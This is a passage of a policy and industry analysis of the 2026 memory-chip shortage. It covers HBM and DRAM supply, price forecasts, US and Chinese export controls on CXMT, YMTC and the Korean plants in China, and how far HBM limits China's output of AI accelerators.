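HBM needs about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits, so a maker that switches wafers to HBM produces less memory overall. If it starts 100,000 DDR5 wafers a month and switches 10,000 of them to HBM, its DDR5 output falls by 10%. The new HBM replaces only about a third of the lost bits, so total output in bits drops by almost 7%.

AI servers also need ordinary DRAM for their main processors and flash drives for data, so data centres compete with phone and computer makers for the remaining memory too. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites estimates that data centres will take 50 to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026. Part of that range may come from what each estimate counts. Data centres' share is larger by revenue than by bits, because HBM costs more per bit.

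Large cloud companies can pay more and sign contracts for several years, so smaller customers get what remains. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, so that it could serve bigger customers. Carmakers are in a particularly weak position because they need a long time to approve a new part and so cannot change suppliers quickly.

New plants will take years to ease the shortage. Samsung and SK hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on plants in South Korea, according to CSIS. Micron's first new plant in Idaho won't open before 2027. Intel's chief executive expected no relief until 2028, and SK hynix's chief executive predicted that demand would still exceed supply in 2030.

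Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. The sources may mean the supply left for customers without long-term contracts, since total output can hardly fall that far while the makers are moving to denser nodes and Micron expects industry shipments to grow by about 20% in 2027.

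Some buyers blame collusion. In November 2026, a federal judge in California, Noël Wise, refused to dismiss a proposed class action accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of conspiring to restrict ordinary DRAM, as reported in LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026). Wise found the accusation plausible enough to proceed but did not find it true. In 2022 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case. The makers can also argue that each could have decided separately that HBM and server memory were more profitable.

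### Prices and forecasts

Makers and their large customers usually negotiate contract prices every quarter. In February 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90 to 95% in the first quarter. By the end of the year, increases were much smaller. The next table gives TrendForce's later forecasts of quarter-to-quarter price changes.

| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM | Flash |
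|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | up 10–15% | up 15–20% |
| First quarter of 2027 | up 5–10% | down 0–5% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | up 3–8% | down for all product types |
| Third quarter of 2027 | up 0–5% | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | up 0–5% | – |
| First quarter of 2028 | first broad fall | – |

The DRAM forecasts through 2027 come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), and the 2028 forecast comes from GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). The flash forecasts come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) and Kwon's *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (2026).

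If these forecasts are right, DRAM will cost 8 to 31% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Morales (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* that memory makers expect the shortage to last years longer than TrendForce does. The makers have an interest in that view, because customers who fear a long shortage are more willing to sign long contracts.

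Samsung was reportedly seeking a larger price increase for the fourth quarter, about 20%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026). This is consistent with the table, which covers only ordinary DRAM, because HBM and server memory led Samsung's increase.

TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion. If shipments grow by 20%, the average price would have to rise by about 40%. Most of that rise would come from price increases during 2026. Flash revenue would grow by 29% on 25 to 30% more output, so the average flash price in 2027 would be about the same as in 2026, even though prices would fall during 2027.

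Chinese cloud companies are the main reason the outlooks differ. They began cutting their 2027 orders for flash drives in the fourth quarter, partly because they could not get enough AI processors to use with them, according to Kwon. American limits on processors probably contributed to this lack of processors, and so would also have reduced demand for flash. Chinese companies cut orders for server DRAM as well, but North American companies quickly took the chips.

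TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending rises by 98% and then by 50%. These figures imply that spending on memory will more than double in 2027 and that spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, will fall by about 9%, which would be surprising during an AI boom. TrendForce made the estimate in August and has since lowered its forecasts of memory revenue, so the 68% may be too high.

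TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. A 36 GB stack would then cost about $860 to $1,580.

Consumers pay for the shortage through higher electronics prices. DRAM accounts for up to 30% of the input costs of a phone or laptop, according to CSIS. Dell expected to raise computer prices by 15 to 20% going into 2026. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors in July that the company faced a "100-year flood on the memory pricing", as Ang reports.

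### Korean plants in China

Samsung and SK hynix together have three large memory plants in China. The shares below are common industry estimates from around 2023 and have probably changed as both companies expanded in South Korea.

| Plant | Owner | Product | Approximate share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | Flash | 40% |
| Wuxi | SK hynix | DRAM | 40% |
| Dalian | SK hynix, which bought it from Intel | Flash | 20% |

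Kwon gives Samsung 28% and SK hynix 19% of flash revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If the older shares still apply, the Xi'an and Dalian plants make about 15% of the world's flash, which is probably more than YMTC makes. Even if the Wuxi plant has only a third of SK hynix's DRAM capacity, it starts nearly 200,000 wafers a month, about a tenth of the combined capacity of the four largest makers.

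All three plants make chips beyond the American limits, so the October 2022 rule applied to them as well as to Chinese companies. BIS gave Samsung and SK hynix permission to keep importing equipment for one year. In October 2023, it replaced this with open-ended permission by expanding the companies' status as "validated end-users", to whom exporters can send approved goods without a separate licence. The plants still could not get EUV scanners, and SK hynix reportedly planned to send wafers from Wuxi to South Korea for the EUV steps.

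On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It said it intended to license the goods the plants needed to keep running, but not goods to expand capacity or upgrade technology. It expected the change to add 1,000 licence applications a year, compared with the 25 it had originally estimated for the 2022 end-use rule.

At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that the United States had approved yearly licences for equipment going to the two companies' Chinese plants in 2026, so they didn't have to apply separately for every shipment. A plant can keep running under a yearly licence, but planning is difficult because moving to a new generation can take longer than a year and a company can't predict every part that will break.

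Even so, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese flash plants through 2027 to upgrade existing lines. This seems to conflict with BIS's statement that it would not license upgrades. The licence terms are not public, but the companies may be using machines they received before 2026, or the yearly licences may allow more than BIS first suggested.

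Upgrades are also the best way for these plants to produce more under American subsidy rules. Companies that accept US chip subsidies may increase advanced capacity in China by no more than 5% over ten years, measured in wafers rather than bits. Samsung's 236-layer flash stores about twice as much per square millimetre as its 128-layer flash, so a plant that switches to the newer flash can roughly double its output of bits without processing more wafers.

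A strict ban on equipment for these plants would reduce supply from two of the companies that the United States relies on. It would also help YMTC and CXMT, because customers would have fewer alternatives. The harm would be greatest at the Wuxi DRAM plant, since forecasters expect DRAM to stay scarce in 2027 while flash becomes cheaper. But an open-ended exemption also carries a risk for the United States, because it lets advanced plants grow in China, where the government could one day seize them or pressure their owners.

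### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. The definition includes companies that contribute to China's policy of combining military and civilian industry, so a company can be on the list without selling weapons. The Pentagon added YMTC in January 2024 and CXMT in January 2025.

In February 2026, the Pentagon published a notice removing both companies from its list. It withdrew the notice the same day, according to *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. CSIS describes the removal as brief and unexplained. The Pentagon's next update, in June, included both companies. Global Times calls this a relisting, while Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation*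 (2026) says the Pentagon kept CXMT on the list. Evertiq's wording is probably more accurate, because a notice withdrawn the same day probably never took legal effect.

CXMT sued the Pentagon in a federal court in Washington on 28 August. It argues that its chips are for civilian and commercial use, that the Pentagon lacks evidence for the listing and that the decision violated its right to due process. Mark Shi, a Shanghai lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), thinks the case will test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to justify a listing.

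Shi also cites recent cases as evidence that American judges are willing to examine the Pentagon's reasons and grant temporary relief. But in 2025, a district judge upheld the listings of the laser sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI.

### What the list forbids, and the purchasing ban of 2027

The Pentagon's list is easy to confuse with other American restrictions on the same companies. The table compares the main ones.

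| Measure | Memory makers covered | What it restricts | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use rule | CXMT and YMTC plants making advanced chips | Supplying the plants without a licence | October 2022 |
| Entity List | YMTC | Supplying the company without a licence | December 2022 |
| Pentagon list | CXMT and YMTC | Defence Department contracts with the companies | June 2026 |
| Federal purchasing ban | CXMT and YMTC | Federal purchases of electronics containing their chips | December 2027 |

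None of these measures prohibits an American company from buying CXMT's memory for a phone it sells to the public. Export rules cover what CXMT and YMTC can receive, not their sales. The rules can still complicate a purchase, because a customer's engineers may need to share technical data with the chipmaker, and sharing it with YMTC may require a licence.

The Pentagon list had few direct consequences until 30 June 2026, when the Defence Department had to stop signing contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027, it also cannot buy their goods through other suppliers. The 2027 restriction exempts components, so it probably doesn't apply to a memory chip inside another company's laptop. The Defence Department also cannot sign contracts with companies that employ lobbyists who work for listed companies. The damage to a listed company's reputation may matter more than any of these restrictions.

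The federal purchasing ban comes from section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 and takes effect on 23 December 2027. It is broader because it applies to all federal agencies and specifically covers chips inside other products. The law names CXMT, YMTC and the chipmaker SMIC, so CXMT would still be subject to it after winning its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Agencies can keep equipment they already own, and the law allows some waivers.

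A computer maker that sells to both consumers and federal agencies would have to keep Chinese memory out of the models it offers agencies. It could run separate production lines, but would then need reliable records of which chips went into which product.

### The dispute over buying Chinese memory

Apple has argued most openly for buying Chinese memory. It negotiated with CXMT and YMTC, four years after dropping its plan to use YMTC's flash. Nikkei Asia reported in February 2026 that HP, Dell, Acer and Asus were also considering Chinese suppliers. On 30 July, senators led by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Chuck Schumer urged Apple to abandon the idea. They warned that Apple would become dependent on a company that the Pentagon had designated as a Chinese military company.

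Supporters can argue that ordinary memory is a standard product and that buying it gives CXMT no American technology. CXMT is already the fourth-largest DRAM maker, and its chips are in phones sold in China. Apple could use CXMT's chips only in products it sells in China, an option CSIS discusses, and use Korean and American memory elsewhere. Consumers might benefit, and so might makers of medical devices or telecoms equipment with less bargaining power than Apple.

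A new customer does not by itself increase the supply of memory, which weakens this case. If CXMT already sells everything it makes, an order from Apple takes chips away from Chinese phone and computer makers, which then have to buy more from Samsung or SK hynix. Apple would gain another supplier and a stronger position in price negotiations, but the worldwide shortage would be about as severe. Apple's orders would increase supply only if they led CXMT to build plants sooner or run existing ones harder.

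The opponents' strongest argument concerns what might happen after the shortage. CXMT could use foreign customers to justify expansion, then use Chinese state support to keep selling cheaply when prices fall. Micron might then cut investment, leaving American companies more dependent on foreign memory. The US government gave a similar reason for restricting Jinhua in 2018. A large customer that had designed its products around CXMT's chips would also be vulnerable if either government stopped the trade.

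The senators' warning about dependence is less convincing for small purchases. Kong Tuan Yuen of the National University of Singapore told Ang that most global companies would use CXMT only as a second source. CXMT also does not currently need Apple's money, given its high margins and successful share sale. Passing Apple's tests could still help it persuade other foreign customers that its chips are reliable.

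Samsung, SK hynix and Micron also oppose opening the market further to Chinese makers, and argue that government intervention could distort the market. Their warning deserves some scepticism, since they profit from the shortage. CSIS notes that Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, and that government support aims to raise this to 10% over the next decade. Keeping Chinese memory out therefore does little in the near term to shift supply to American plants. It mainly preserves dependence on plants in allied countries and on the Korean-owned plants in China.

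Nine American industry associations have asked the government to help expand memory capacity in the United States and allied countries, reserve a share of existing capacity for consumer products, and review how it spends chip subsidies. Reserving capacity could help them quickly, but only by taking memory from data centres.

### The bill on chipmaking machines

The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China. It is one of three China-related chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The other two cover AI processors. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

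On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act might be delayed until 2027. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the act. The House could vote on the bill within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The MATCH Act is not yet law, because the Senate would also have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it.

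Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new text is weaker than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical machines that China can currently buy. The ban would matter most for machines from Japan and the Netherlands, which BIS exempted from its broadest rules in December 2024. ASML already cannot send EUV scanners to China, so among its products the ban would affect immersion scanners most.

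CXMT needs immersion scanners for every planned expansion. Losing access to new ones would limit its HBM output, as the bill's supporters want, but would also reduce the ordinary DRAM it adds to the world market. A ban covering all of China would also affect Samsung's and SK hynix's plants there unless it exempted them.

BIS could tighten its memory limits without Congress, but it has left them unchanged since January 2025.

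### China's own measures

In May 2023, China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, citing security risks. Micron reportedly decided in 2025 to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China. The ban left more of that market to Chinese and Korean makers.

In October 2025, China announced export controls on rare earths that, like the American rules, set thresholds by chip generation. It would review applications case by case if the materials were for logic chips at 14 nm or below, close to the American limit, or for memory with 256 layers or more, twice the American limit. By layer count, the memory threshold would cover the newest flash from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, but not Kioxia's 218-layer chip. China suspended these controls in November 2025 for one year as part of a trade truce with the United States. It also suspended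 until 27 November 2026 its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

China supports its toolmakers by steering demand to them. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to use Chinese machines for at least half of the equipment in new capacity, with exceptions where suitable ones were unavailable. The MATCH Act would also increase demand for Chinese tools, because Chinese plants would have fewer foreign machines to choose from.

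The Chinese government has also drafted export controls on hybrid bonding, the technology behind YMTC's Xtacking. These could give it a say over patent licences like those that Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly agreed with YMTC. Patents are public, but the government could still block new licences, which would expose a foreign maker to lawsuits, or prevent YMTC from sharing unpublished knowledge about how to get good yields. The effect on existing licences would depend on the final wording.

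Beijing has so far responded to the American bills mainly with statements. In July 2026, it denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If China retaliates in the memory industry, restricting rare earths would hurt foreign makers sooner than restricting bonding patents, since every plant needs materials but only makers of the newest flash need the patents.

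## How far memory limits AI training hardware at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, China can make more AI processor dies than it can supply with HBM. Huawei, its largest designer of AI accelerators, therefore pairs many of its dies with slower memory. How much the HBM shortage limits training depends on how many stacks Chinese makers can produce and how well other memory can replace them. Flash hardly limits training.

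### From HBM wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators that a supply of HBM wafers can support is:

accelerators per month = HBM wafers per month × good dies per wafer × stack yield ÷ (DRAM dies per stack × stacks per accelerator)

In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to start nearly 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from about 5,000 a month at the end of 2025. The Next Platform puts the area of an HBM die at 100 to 125 mm². A 300 mm wafer has room for about 580 whole dies of 110 mm² each.

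The accelerator in this example is the cheaper version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, with 96 GB of memory. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has four memory stacks, probably with eight DRAM dies each.

The low-yield case uses the yields that Wang and colleagues model for CXMT's 8-high HBM3. In the high-yield case, 85% of dies work, which is the lower end of what they consider mature for this DRAM generation. A stack yield of 82% then brings the overall yield to 70%, the figure reported for SK hynix.

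| Step | Low yield | High yield |
|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers per month | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Whole dies per wafer | 580 | 580 |
| Share of dies that work | 35% | 85% |
| Good dies per wafer | 203 | 493 |
| DRAM dies per stack | 8 | 8 |
| Stack yield | 70% | 82% |
| Good stacks per month | 533,000 | 1,516,000 |
| Stacks per accelerator | 4 | 4 |
| Accelerators per month | 133,000 | 379,000 |

Some accelerators also fail when the packaging company joins the memory stacks to the processor. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips, the totals fall to 107,000 and 303,000.

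Both cases assume an optimistic capacity per stack. Four 8-high stacks reach 96 GB only with 24 Gb dies, and CXMT may need its newest process to fit 24 Gb into 110 mm². With 16 Gb dies, 96 GB would take six stacks, so the number of accelerators would fall by a third.

The number of wafers is also uncertain. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) reports that CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, which would double every result. The lower figure fits the company's accounts better. About 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary DRAM, and its prospectus doesn't mention HBM, according to Wang and colleagues.

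In the low-yield case, CXMT loses far more dies before stacking than during it. Perfect stacking would raise output by 43%, while doubling the share of good dies would double output. Wang and colleagues still call stacking the main obstacle, perhaps because they expect it to become much harder with 12-high stacks.

### How much HBM China made in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so the rates above apply from about May 2027. Accelerators finished in 2026 needed wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's wafer starts rose steadily from zero to 5,000 a month by the end of 2025, and then to 30,000 by the end of 2026, it started about 100,000 wafers in that period. At low yield, those wafers would produce about 1.8 million stacks.

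Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM. After packaging losses, that would be enough for about 270,000 of the 96 GB accelerators. The next table compares that figure with published estimates for 2026.

| Source | Chinese-made stacks | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation above | 1.8 million | 270,000 with four stacks (Huawei only) |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | about 2 million | 250,000–300,000 with eight stacks |
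| Epoch AI | – | 240,000 with four stacks (Huawei only) |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | about 7 million | 600,000 with eight stacks |

The SemiAnalysis forecast comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) gives the forecast's figure as 7 million dies, but its arithmetic only works if these are finished stacks. CXMT would have needed almost 400,000 HBM wafers to make that many stacks at low yield.

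The first three estimates are close partly because they aren't independent. Epoch AI and the calculation above both use SemiAnalysis's wafer figures.

All four may be too high. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Huawei received more than a million Chinese-made HBM stacks during the year, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's report in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. Without those stacks, Huawei would have made about 1.26 million accelerators instead of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI estimates.

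### Stocks and Huawei's production

Imported HBM supported most of Huawei's earlier production. China had acquired about 13 million stacks, according to Patel and colleagues, mostly before the December 2024 limit. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the limit's announcement and its compliance date. CXMT would need more than a year to make that many at the low-yield rate for the end of 2026.

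Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, it had about 2.8 million left at the start of 2026. That is 10.4 million received, minus about 7.6 million used in its Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators, including packaging losses. The remaining stacks were enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, which have eight stacks each. Epoch AI expected Huawei to use them all in 2026.

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of Huawei's production in 2026. It includes diverted HBM, for which the estimates are highly speculative.

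| Accelerator | Memory | Number | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and diverted HBM | 430,000 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | Diverted HBM | 80,000 | 4.0 |

Half of the accelerators have no HBM, and only 16% have Chinese HBM. Together, the 1.5 million accelerators have the computing speed of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to ship in 2026. The 950PR accounts for about 43% of Huawei's total.

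Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They also considered LPDDR unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI's figures suggest they were right about the HBM shortage but underestimated how willing Huawei was to sell accelerators without HBM.

### Whether memory or logic is scarcer

The 950DT has two processor dies of about 400 mm² each. A logic wafer has room for about 143 of these dies. Epoch AI uses an illustrative yield of 70% for Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors. At the same defect density, 35% of the 400 mm² dies would work, or about 50 per wafer, enough for 25 accelerators.

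At that yield, Huawei would need about 5,300 logic wafers a month to match the low-yield supply of HBM and 15,200 to match the high-yield supply. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, which makes the logic dies, to have at least 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Even if only 15% of the logic dies worked, matching the low-yield HBM supply would take about 12,400 wafers a month, or about a fifth of that capacity. SMIC also needs advanced wafers for phone processors and other AI chips, but memory is still scarcer than logic capacity.

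Buyers and sellers behave as if memory were limiting AI training hardware. In trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its limits on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised accelerator prices by 20 to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose. In early December, Huawei asked prospective customers for its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026).

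Logic dies aren't plentiful either. Huawei had relied on about 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and Epoch AI thinks it chose smaller dies for the 950 because SMIC's yields are poor. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend chips, that would be enough for 500,000 accelerators. The next table shows how many HBM wafers would match that supply, assuming the 960DT has twice as much logic as the 950DT. This is plausible because Huawei plans to make the 960DT twice as fast on the same process. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the 960DT's memory as 288 GB.

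| Accelerator | Accelerators from 20,000 logic wafers | HBM wafers needed at 25% yield | HBM wafers needed at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, 96 GB | 500,000 | 113,000 | 40,000 |
| 960DT, 288 GB | 250,000 | 169,000 | 59,000 |

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. At high yield, logic could become scarcer than memory during 2028, or slightly earlier if Huawei kept to 96 GB. At today's yield, memory would remain scarcer throughout 2028. Other Chinese designers will also want a share of the logic and memory.

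Because ordinary DRAM earns CXMT more, Wang and colleagues assume that the Chinese government will press the company to make more HBM.

Epoch AI also expects the constraint to shift by 2028, but towards the quality of the logic chips. It estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028. NVIDIA's advantage in computing speed per gigabyte of HBM grows from 2.7 to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing speed of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei could pair more logic with each gigabyte, but it would then need more of SMIC's wafers.

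### What the substitutes lose

Most substitutes for current HBM are slower. The table compares HBM types with an HBM3E stack at 1,200 GB/s. It compares the memory in the 950PR with the HBM in the 950DT because both accelerators have the same processor dies.

| Substitute | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Compared with | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own HBM in the 950DT | about 1,000 per stack | HBM3E stack | 17% |
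| HBM3 | 819 per stack | HBM3E stack | 32% |
| HBM2E | 410–461 per stack | HBM3E stack | 62–66% |
| HBM2 | 256–307 per stack | HBM3E stack | 74–79% |
| LPDDR-type memory in the 950PR | 1,600 per accelerator | 950DT | 60% |
| Custom DRAM stacked on logic | – | – | Unknown |

Huawei's own HBM loses the least, but Huawei hasn't named its manufacturer. AI Frontiers suggests it might be CXMT, or Huawei itself working with partners. If CXMT makes it, selling it under Huawei's brand doesn't add to China's total supply. The CXMT-made stacks may also perform below their specification, as CXMT's HBM3E reportedly did in tests.

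A designer can make up for older HBM by using more stacks. The 910C uses eight stacks of HBM2E to reach 3.2 TB/s, almost as much bandwidth as an H100. But this uses up scarce HBM stacks faster, and US export controls also cover HBM2E.

With LPDDR, the 950PR needs no HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in volume, so Huawei can build the chip in large numbers. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt. Prefill processes many tokens at once, as does training on existing text. With 8-bit numbers, the 950PR takes as long to do the arithmetic as to load the weights when a batch has about 310 tokens, compared with 125 for the 950DT. Training batches usually contain thousands of tokens, so LPDDR should not slow the large matrix multiplications.

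Cutting memory bandwidth by 60% would slow operations other than matrix multiplication. These took 39% of the time when Ivanov and colleagues trained BERT. If all of that time depended on memory speed, the cut would make training take almost 60% longer, though newer software would reduce the slowdown. Reinforcement learning would slow down more, because the model spends about 70% of each step generating answers. If memory speed limited all of that time, each step would take about twice as long.

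Stacking DRAM directly on the processor could preserve or even increase bandwidth, because the memory can connect across the processor's whole surface, while ordinary HBM connects through its edges. *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have made several sample chips with 3D DRAM. It is still uncertain whether these chips can match HBM, and their yield in volume production is unknown.

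Huawei plans to present a custom HBM in February 2027 with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4. If each line ran at HBM3's 6.4 gigabits per second, a stack would deliver about 3,280 GB/s, slightly more than Samsung's HBM4. According to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026), the design has five layers of silicon joined by hybrid bonding.

As with YMTC's bonded flash, the yields of the wafers multiply. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, 59% of the five-layer stacks would have no faulty layer. At 35%, the low-yield figure used for CXMT, about 0.5% would. Huawei would need much better wafers or ways to bypass faults, and a conference paper is not evidence that Huawei can make the design in volume.

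### HBM inside licensed processors

Chinese companies can also get HBM by importing complete processors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how American licensing in January 2026 made it possible again to sell NVIDIA's H200 to China. An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E, which provide 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. It has 20% more bandwidth than the 950DT and about twice the computing speed.

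A shipment of 100,000 H200s would bring 600,000 HBM stacks into China, more than CXMT could make in a month at low yield. The stacks would be faster than CXMT's, and the processors would not need SMIC's wafers. A few hundred thousand licensed H200s could therefore add more training capacity than all the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expected Huawei to use in 2026. But licences don't guarantee deliveries, and Chinese cloud companies were still short of AI processors in the fourth quarter.

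### Flash and the size of a checkpoint

During training, software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume after a failure. A common method keeps each weight as a 2-byte number for fast arithmetic and a 4-byte number for accuracy. It also stores two running averages of past changes to the weight, at 4 bytes each. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint takes up:

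1,000,000,000,000 × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 terabytes (TB)

The next table shows how much silicon such a checkpoint needs with three generations of YMTC's flash. The last column is for 100 checkpoints, or 1.4 petabytes. It includes only the memory-cell wafers, estimated by area, and leaves out faulty dies and the second wafer, which holds the circuits.

| Flash layers | Dies per checkpoint | Silicon per checkpoint (mm²) | Wafers for 100 checkpoints |
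|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 438 | 25,300 | 36 |
| 128 | 219 | 13,200 | 19 |
| 232 | 110 | 7,500 | 11 |

Even with 64-layer flash, well below the American limit, storing 100 checkpoints would take only 36 wafers. If half the dies failed, it would take 72, a tiny part of YMTC's expected 200,000 wafers a month.

Flash wear isn't a problem either. A run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days writes about 30 petabytes. Spread over 1.4 petabytes of flash, that is about 22 writes per cell, and flash cells usually last for thousands.

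Older flash would mainly take up more space and cost more. The 100 checkpoints would fit on about 90 drives of 15 TB. If 64-layer chips cut the capacity of each drive in proportion to their density, the checkpoints would need about 310 drives. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, with eight to a server, has 1,250 servers, so it would need about one drive for every four servers. More drives can also speed up saving, because they can all write at once. Training data needs more space, but the same reasoning applies. A Chinese AI company can also still buy newer flash from abroad.

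Flash may become more important as a way to save HBM. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, moves some of the model's intermediate results from HBM to flash drives. MiniMax says each 950DT produces 1,589 tokens per second with M4, as many as other models produce on NVIDIA's GB300. Because the models differ, the comparison doesn't prove that the two processors are equally fast, but it suggests that model design and software can partly make up for a lack of HBM when generating text. Companies that use this method need many fast drives, but the number of layers in each flash chip matters little.

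### Four levers compared

Governments that want to limit Chinese AI training through memory can restrict finished HBM or the machines needed at three stages of production.

| Lever | Speed | What it constrains | Side effects on allied supply | Ease of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished HBM | Months, once stocks run out | Current accelerator output | Small during a shortage, as other customers take the stacks | Hard in the short term; LPDDR replaces some |
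| DRAM tools | Years | All Chinese DRAM, including HBM | Large: less ordinary DRAM, lost tool sales, risk to Korean plants in China | Scanners hard, many other tools easier |
| HBM packaging tools | One to three years | Stacks, with little effect on ordinary DRAM | Small for DRAM, larger for European and Japanese toolmakers | Moderate: slower machines and Chinese packaging firms |
| Flash tools | Years | Storage cost and space | Less flash, risk to Korean plants in China | Easy for training: more drives or imports |

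Export controls on finished HBM work the fastest. They are also easy to target, because only three companies make HBM at a globally competitive scale, according to *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026). Their main weaknesses are stockpiling before they take effect and processors exported under license. They become less useful as CXMT improves.

Limits on DRAM tools last longer but affect much more than AI. CXMT is expected to produce 350,000 wafers a month, with 30,000 going to HBM, so a control that cut all of its production equally would remove almost 11 wafers of ordinary DRAM for every HBM wafer. It would also take time to work, because CXMT probably has enough machines for its HBM plans through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers.

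Packaging tools are a narrower target for export controls. If CXMT couldn't stack its dies, it could use the wafers for ordinary DRAM and get over three times as many bits from them. An effective control could therefore increase the world's supply of ordinary memory while reducing China's supply of HBM.

Such a control would be hard to enforce, though. Epoch AI lists wafer bonders, dicing machines and bond-inspection tools as uncontrolled, and TSV etchers as only partly controlled, because Chinese companies can still buy them from Tokyo Electron. Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonding machines, earned 45% of its revenue in China by the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half. China also has its own packaging companies, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026. Patel and colleagues note that older bonding machines can do the job more slowly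 without raising costs much.

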